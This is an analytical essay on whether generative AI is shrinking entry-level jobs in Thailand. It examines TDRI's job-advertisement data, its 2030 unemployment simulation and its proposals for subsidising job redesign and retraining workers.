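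Firms give juniors routine work such as preparing documents and basic analysis. AI does this work well, so a senior employee who uses it may not need a junior's help. Chuaikaew, a 21-year-old Thai engineering student, told Finance & Development (2026), the International Monetary Fund's magazine, that "you don't need the junior engineer to do the work". This is one student's impression, and employers may see it differently.

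Young Thai graduates have trouble finding work. SCB EIC reports that unemployment among graduates aged 15 to 24 rose from 16.1% in the first quarter of 2025 to 18.9% in the second. The rate for everyone in that age group was 5.9%. Among graduates of all ages, it was only 1.6% a year later, because most older graduates already have jobs. Of the 401,000 people unemployed in the second quarter of 2026, Bangkok Bank counts 192,000 who had never worked. About 165,000 of them (85.9%) were under 25, or two in five of all unemployed people.

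In the online job advertisements TDRI studied, only 22% of positions in the last quarter of 2024 were open to people without experience, while more than 63% required it. Figures for one quarter cannot show whether the share open to beginners was falling. To support its claim, TDRI would need to show that openings for beginners had declined faster in occupations exposed to AI than in others. It could try to test this because it classifies advertisements by occupation and has counted those that require experience.

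Weak economic growth could also explain much of the difficulty. SCB EIC blames a slow recovery in manufacturing, fewer foreign tourists and uncertainty over American tariffs. By mid-2025 Thailand had over 500,000 fewer jobs than at its 2023 peak, and more people were working short hours. Firms under pressure often stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone, which hurts people who don't yet have a job. In The Nation's *Thai Economy*, the NESDC also linked poor job creation to the slowdown, and to the closure of more than 24,000 small and medium-sized businesses and 1,234 factories.

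TDRI's records show that job advertisements closely follow the economy. In the first seven months of 2020, during the pandemic, openings fell by 69% from a year earlier, and those for technicians fell by 86%. Generative AI did not cause these falls. Timing also favours the economic explanation. According to The Nation's *Thailand’s unemployment rises as new graduates struggle* (2025), recent graduates aged 20 to 24 were already the largest group of unemployed people in the last quarter of 2024, before much of the rise in demand for AI skills.

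Weak growth explains less of what happened in 2026. Thairath's *Labor and Household Debt Shake Thai Society in 2026* (2026) reports that 41.2 million people had work in the first quarter, 4.6% more than a year earlier. But farming led the increase, and farms offer few of the jobs graduates train for. Across the two quarters TDRI compares, job advertisements rose and the overall unemployment rate fell from 1.1% to 1.0%. If graduates under 25 are still doing as badly as in 2025, something besides a general shortage of jobs must be holding them back.

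AI could explain that, but so could an older mismatch between what graduates offer and what employers want. A presentation on Thailand published by the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training (JILPT, 2026) found that 52% of unemployed Thais had a degree. It cites entry-level posts that demand experience, weak links between universities and employers, and the concentration of jobs in Bangkok. In July 2026, a government job platform had more than 300,000 vacancies while over 25,000 graduates were looking for work. The mismatch explains high graduate unemployment better than it explains a sudden rise.

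American evidence suggests how AI could make first jobs harder to get without reducing their number. PwC found that entry-level roles exposed to AI grew by 35% after 2019, while other entry-level roles declined by 10%. But the exposed roles were seven times as likely to require skills that employers usually expect of senior staff, such as judgement and leadership. Thai employers may also be raising their requirements when they ask clerical applicants for AI skills. Thairath blames both tight company budgets and AI for the graduates' difficulties, which is probably right. TDRI's claim that AI is already closing off entry-level work is plausible but unproven, because TDRI has not published evidence that separates the effect of AI from that of tight budgets.

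### What the advertisements miss

Online advertisements cover only part of any labour market. Malaysia's statistics department (DOSM) warns in *Job Vacancies Advertised Online* that its counts do not represent all job offers in the country. The Asian Development Bank's *Leveraging Online Job Portal Data in Asia and the Pacific* (2024), which examined 34 job sites in 12 economies, attributes much of the gap to low digitalisation and informal work. Both factors matter in Thailand, where most workers are informal and a food stall or family farm is unlikely to recruit through a website.

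The gap matters less for a study of generative AI than for one of the whole economy, because most of the exposed workers have salaried office jobs of the kind firms advertise online. But companies also fill posts through referrals, internal moves and internships. If an employer began hiring its interns directly, TDRI would count fewer openings for beginners even if as many beginners were starting work. A displaced clerk who turned to app-based driving would also drop out of the data.

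Advertisements also don't record dismissals. An accounting firm that dismissed three accountants and advertised for one who could use AI would add to TDRI's count of accountant vacancies, so the 7% rise does not prove that more accountants had jobs. Large-scale dismissals seem unlikely so far, because the ILO had found no major wave of layoffs in ASEAN by July 2026, according to Bangkokbiznews. But firms can also shrink by not replacing people who resign, which would reduce advertisements without any layoffs.

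## The unemployment simulation and TDRI's policy proposals

At the October 2026 conference, Hiranyatrakul presented a TDRI simulation that estimates how many people will lose work, which exposure scores and job advertisements do not measure. In the simulation's worst case, unemployment in Thailand rises from about 1% in 2026 to 3.66% in 2030.

### The worst case for 2030

The scenario, as reported by Bangkokbiznews, assumes that AI can do 80% of thinking work by 2030 and that Thai businesses adopt AI at a rate of 60%. Under these conditions, the "overall wage rate" falls by 1%. The government collects less income tax and spends more on the unemployed, and the social security fund could become unstable. Most exposed workers are salaried office staff of the kind who pay into that fund, so those who lose their jobs stop contributing and may start claiming benefits.

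The 60% could be either the share of firms that use AI or the share of AI's potential uses that firms adopt. A company with one chatbot subscription would count fully under the first reading but hardly at all under the second.

Thailand had 41.2 million people in work in early 2026, as Thairath reports, and about 390,000 unemployed, so its labour force was roughly 41.6 million. The worst-case unemployment rate of 3.66% would mean about 1.5 million unemployed, about 1.1 million more than the 401,000 in the second quarter of 2026. That increase is half the number of people TDRI counts in exposed occupations.

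TDRI does not appear to have published the model's type, its equations or any milder scenarios. The type can greatly affect the unemployment estimate. If wages and prices adjust freely in the model, displaced workers find other jobs at lower pay, and unemployment rises only if the modeller assumes some obstacle, such as months spent searching or retraining. A simpler calculation counts everyone whose job disappears as unemployed.

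### A rough check

A short multiplication gives almost the same rate, although nothing shows that TDRI used it:

5.6% × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 2.7%

The simulation multiplies the share of workers in exposed occupations (5.6%) by the share of thinking work AI can do (0.8) and the rate of adoption (0.6), which gives about 2.7%. Adding present unemployment of about 1% brings the total to 3.7%.

The match may be a coincidence. If it is not, the worst case in effect assumes that 48% of workers in exposed occupations lose their jobs and none finds another. The wage figure suggests that TDRI's model does more than apply this assumption. If 2.7% of workers lost their jobs and nothing else changed, total wages would fall by about 2.7%, and probably by more, because exposed workers are relatively well paid. A fall of only 1% means either that other people's pay rises in the model or that the figure refers to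 the average pay of those still working.

The multiplication leaves out several effects that would keep unemployment lower. AI could make services cheaper, leaving customers more money to spend on other things, which would create jobs. Firms would also need people for work that does not exist yet. A displaced clerk might become a shop assistant and earn less, but she would not be unemployed. The multiplication also leaves out effects that would make unemployment higher. People without salaries spend less, which hurts the shops they used to buy from, and by 2030 AI will probably be able to do work in occupations outside TDRI's 2.2 million.

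Hiring data so far point to a milder effect than the loss of 48% of existing jobs. In *AI reshapes global labor market, opens new paths to entrepreneurship*, Liu (2026) quotes Divya Kirti, an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), who cited research showing that hiring demand had fallen by about 10% in jobs where AI is more useful. Kirti added that employers still wanted people in these jobs, provided they could use AI to do more.

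Adoption of 60% by 2030 is the less likely of the scenario's two conditions. Most firms in Singapore had not begun to adopt AI in early 2026, and Thai firms save less by replacing workers because Thai wages are lower. With 30% adoption, the same multiplication gives an unemployment rate of about 2.3%. The 80% assumption is less extreme, because AI has improved so quickly that it may be able to do more than that by 2030.

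### The case for good jobs

TDRI's policy response builds on an idea from its previous annual conference, in November 2025. Somkiat argued there that Thailand's main problem was the many people who work but do not earn enough, rather than unemployment. Nation Thailand's *TDRI warns Thailand risks falling behind ASEAN* (2025) reports that he proposed creating "good jobs" with adequate income, benefits, safety and career advancement. He cited average growth per head of only 0.1% between 2021 and 2024 and a decline in workers' share of national output.

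Somkiat expected good jobs to come from high-value farming, better tourism and food services, film production, and "modern services" such as chip design, IT, professional work and the creative industries. A year later, Hiranyatrakul named accountants, marketers and creative workers among those AI could replace. TDRI had therefore been counting on good jobs in some of the occupations it now considers at risk. Film production will still need electricians and extras, but the office-based part of the plan looks weaker than it did in 2025.

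Opening the 2026 conference, TDRI's chairman, Veerathai Santiprabhob, said that many people struggled to find good jobs, according to EconoTimes' *TDRI Chief Links Thai Insecurity to Jobs, Inequality and Public Trust* (2026). He called for better skills, wider access to digital infrastructure for small firms and more effective welfare for vulnerable people.

### Why TDRI wants to steer firms

Hiranyatrakul's argument for government action, as Bangkokbiznews reports it, has three steps:

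1. The government cannot wait for the damage and compensate people afterwards, because that would cost too much.
2. It cannot slow down the use of AI, because Thailand would become less competitive.
3. It should therefore help firms use AI to raise productivity and create good jobs, and discourage them from using it only to cut labour costs.

Workers at risk of replacement earn 27,820 baht a month on average, according to The Nation. By a rough calculation, compensating 1.1 million of them at half that amount for six months would cost about 92 billion baht. TDRI was already worried about public debt, and in January 2026 it included long-term fiscal sustainability among its priorities for the next government, as Nation Thailand's *Thailand's Leading Think Tank Unveils Six Urgent Policy Priorities for Next Government* (2026) reports.

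But compensation goes only to people who have lost work, while prevention also spends money on people who would have kept their jobs anyway, and exposure scores do not identify those people well. A government can also do both, as Singapore, whose subsidy TDRI wants to copy, plans to. *Economic review wraps up with call for Singapore to adapt faster* (Tan, 2026) reports that a government review recommended helping workers sooner after they lose their jobs. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong has also said that support must begin before AI affects workers, according to CNA's *‘Support must begin before workers are affected’* (2026). Singapore can afford both more easily than Thailand can. TDRI does not reject safety nets, and Thai PBS Policy Watch reports that its 2026 conference had a session on the state as people's last resort.

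Thailand's low productivity supports TDRI's warning against slowing AI down. Productivity per worker is nearly twice as high in Malaysia, and Vietnam is about to overtake Thailand, according to Bangkokbiznews' *ไทยติดหล่ม 'ผลิตภาพ' ต่ำเรื้อรัง 'สศช.-OECD-สอท.' แนะยกเครื่องเศรษฐกิจรับมือสูงวัย* (2026). However, competitiveness matters most where Thai firms have foreign rivals. A car-parts exporter that falls behind loses orders, but a Thai hospital's billing office has few competitors abroad, so a delay there would do much less harm.

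A game-theory study that Nation Thailand describes gives a reason to slow AI down. A firm that replaces staff with AI keeps all the savings but bears only part of the resulting fall in consumer spending, because its former employees also bought from other firms. A firm that keeps its staff saves nothing and still loses customers when its competitors cut theirs. Every firm therefore automates, even if all can see that the outcome may hurt them. The researchers call this a "Race to the Cliff". The study supports TDRI's view that no firm can hold back alone, but it also gives the government a reason to restrain all firms at once. TDRI could reply that a Thai government has no power over competitors in Vietnam or China.

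The recommendation to steer firms towards productivity has a different weakness, because higher productivity and lower labour costs are often the same thing. Suppose the Bangkok trading company has two clerks who together process 100 orders a week, and new software enables each of them to process 100 alone. The company keeps both clerks if orders double, but needs only one if orders stay the same. The outcome depends on demand, which a subsidy for AI does not control.

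Another, older doubt is whether governments can influence technology at all. In *Do we need to redirect AI*, Acemoglu (2026) writes that economists tend to presume, among other things, that technology develops independently of policy and always benefits society in the end. He counters with the large effects that automation had on American wages between 1980 and 2016. TDRI's aim is more modest than redirecting AI research. It only wants to change how Thai firms use AI products, which a government has more influence over.

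### The automation tax

HRM Asia reports that Chai Wutiwiwatchai, who directs the state technology centre Nectec, suggested a more forceful approach in 2026, with an automation tax to penalise employers who lay off staff in favour of AI and rules requiring employers to keep people to work alongside it. Chai is also assistant secretary of the National AI Committee, but the tax was not government policy, and TDRI did not propose it.

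Such a tax would make firms pay for some of the harm their layoffs do to others, and the revenue could help fund compensation. But officials would have to show that AI had caused a layoff, and a firm could blame weak sales instead. A firm could also avoid the tax by not replacing people who resign and by hiring fewer beginners. That would further hurt new graduates, who TDRI believes are already suffering from AI.

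### Paying firms to redesign work

Hiranyatrakul proposed three measures, including government support for firms that reorganise and redesign jobs. The proposal is modelled on a Singaporean scheme that pays up to 70% of a firm's costs, to a maximum of S$150,000, to adopt AI, redesign jobs and train staff. Because of this cap, the share covered falls once costs exceed about S$214,000, and a firm with a S$1 million project would get at most 15%.

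Yu (2026), in *Workers shouldn't have to figure out AI on their own*, argues that a national strategy changes little for employees unless firms redesign work job by job. At the trading company, a redesign might have software process the invoices while the two clerks chase late deliveries and look for new buyers. Somebody has to define these new duties and train the clerks to do them.

That work is slow, and Singapore's newest programmes are still small. One helps companies draw up long-term AI plans and train their staff, starting with 24 companies, according to RYT9's *สิงคโปร์เปิดตัวชุดมาตรการหนุนภาคธุรกิจใช้ AI* (2026). In another, more than 280 small businesses are trying AI agents for tasks such as marketing and sales.

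On a larger scale, the subsidy might not cost less than compensation. At about 25 baht to the Singapore dollar, the maximum grant is worth roughly 3.75 million baht. Giving it to 24,000 Thai firms would cost 90 billion baht, about as much as six months of half pay for 1.1 million people. Grants could still be the better use of money if they raised output for years, but some would go to firms that would have bought the software anyway.

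The government would also have to decide what to require of firms in return. Without a condition on employment, the trading company could accept the grant, automate its invoices and then not replace a clerk who resigns. But a strict condition could keep people in jobs for which there is no longer enough work.

### Retraining a clerk as a carer

TDRI also wants the government to guide workers into new occupations using data on what employers need. Bangkokbiznews reports two of TDRI's examples: a graphic designer who moves up to creative director and an office worker who retrains as a qualified carer for the elderly. Only some designers could take the first route, because an agency needs fewer creative directors than designers.

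Retraining as a carer offers more places, since Thailand is ageing quickly, and demand should make the work fairly secure. But TDRI's definition of a good job also requires fair pay and career progression, and TDRI lists elderly care among the jobs that do not pay very well. The 27,820 baht average for workers at risk includes some accountants and marketers, so a clerk probably earns less. With invented figures of 24,000 baht for a clerk and 16,000 for a carer, retraining would cut the clerk's pay by a third.

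Many clerks would also be overqualified. More than half of the workers at risk have a degree, and 2.1 million Thais already work in jobs below their qualifications, according to Bangkokbiznews.

A recognised standard for carers could raise their pay if families were willing to pay more for someone qualified, but many could not afford to. Somkiat has described Thailand as an ageing society with many people in poverty, according to Bangkok Post's *Pundits suggest country embrace artificial intelligence*. The government would therefore have to provide much of the money for better pay, but TDRI rules out compensation because the government's budget is tight. If thousands of clerks retrained as carers at once, they could also push carers' wages down.

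Care work may still be better than unemployment or app-based driving, and a clerk who is used to calming angry customers has some of the skills for it. TDRI's example is a reasonable way to keep people in work, but by TDRI's definition it does not lead to a good job unless carers' pay rises.

Guiding people with data also requires the data to be reliable. According to the Bangkok Post, Somkiat said a TDRI survey had found demand for "hardcore AI skills" in 200,000 positions a quarter in the last three quarters of 2024. But TDRI counted an average of about 214,000 online job advertisements of all kinds a quarter in those months. Nearly all of them would have had to ask for advanced AI skills, so the 200,000 is almost certainly the total number of positions, wrongly described. A ministry that planned courses around it would train far too many AI specialists. Online advertisements may also miss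 much of the demand for carers, because families can find them through friends or neighbours.

### Changes since 2018

TDRI's examples of career changes resemble its 2018 advice. In their column that year, Rukkiatwong and Khwamchareon borrowed five strategies from a book by Thomas Davenport and Julia Kirby. Workers could "step up" to oversee a whole task, "step into" developing AI, "step in" by using AI in their own work, "step narrowly" into a niche too small to automate, or "step aside" into work that depends on empathy. The designer who becomes a creative director is an example of the first strategy, and the clerk who becomes a carer is an example of the last.

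TDRI now proposes a larger role for the government than it did in 2018. In a column that year, it called for a competitive training market, with grants for private training providers, subsidies for workers' course fees and an information system covering the courses. It thought the economy was too complicated for the government to train people on a large scale itself. The column noted that other countries had used these measures, but it didn't include any results. In 2026, TDRI asked the government to influence how employers design jobs and which occupations workers move into.

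The 2018 objection still has some merit, because if the economy is too complicated for officials to run the training, they may also struggle to pick the right occupations. TDRI could answer that workers and private trainers would use good data to make their own choices.

Between those dates, Somkiat criticised the national AI strategy for focusing on the supply of AI, such as infrastructure and trained people. According to the Bangkok Post, he wanted it to also cover demand, by using AI to address slow growth, ageing and poor schooling.

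TDRI's researchers do not all emphasise the danger to jobs. Two days before the 2026 conference, Thai PBS published *ยุค AI ไม่ต้องกลัวตกงาน เพราะจะมีตำแหน่งงานใหม่ๆ เพิ่มขึ้น* (2026), whose title means that people need not fear unemployment in the AI era because new positions will appear. The article lists TDRI's Nonarit Bisonyabut among its keywords, so the hopeful view is presumably Nonarit's. It also reports that AI has already replaced people in many duties, and its optimism depends on workers learning new skills.

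This is compatible with Hiranyatrakul's worst case, because Thailand could gain many new jobs and still have 1.5 million people unemployed if former clerks lacked the skills for them. But if the simulation leaves out new jobs, as the simple multiplication does, Nonarit's view implies that 3.66% is too high.

### The government's response

Searches found no government decision to adopt TDRI's 2026 measures. Deputy Prime Minister Yodchanan Wongsawat, who is also minister for higher education and science, gave a keynote speech at the conference. According to ThaiPublica, Yodchanan spoke mainly about scientific capacity and called for more scientists and engineers, computing power and research.

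Some existing policies overlap with TDRI's proposals. Ten days before the conference, Finance Minister Ekniti Nitithanprapas described SkillBridge, a programme that matches training to the skills that investors in data centres and electronics need. Poosuwan (2026), in *'เอกนิติ' ชูแนวคิด AI in All*, also reports on Nokrasip, an AI assistant that helps small merchants manage their stock and work out their profits. Ekniti said nearly a million merchants were already using it. The government hopes the merchants' businesses will grow enough to hire people.

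HRM Asia reports that the national AI plan has trained about 50,000 people, exceeding its target of 30,000. That target covered engineers, innovators and top graduates, so meeting it offers little to displaced clerks. In June, parliament heatedly debated another scheme, the digital ministry's 1.6 billion baht "TH-AI Passport", according to The Standard's *Mapping Thailand’s AI Ambition* (2026).

In November 2026, the NESDC joined the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Federation of Thai Industries in recommending that small firms use more AI and that employers tie wages to productivity, Bangkokbiznews reports. The wage proposal addresses whether workers get a share of what AI adds to output, which TDRI's subsidy and training measures leave to employers.
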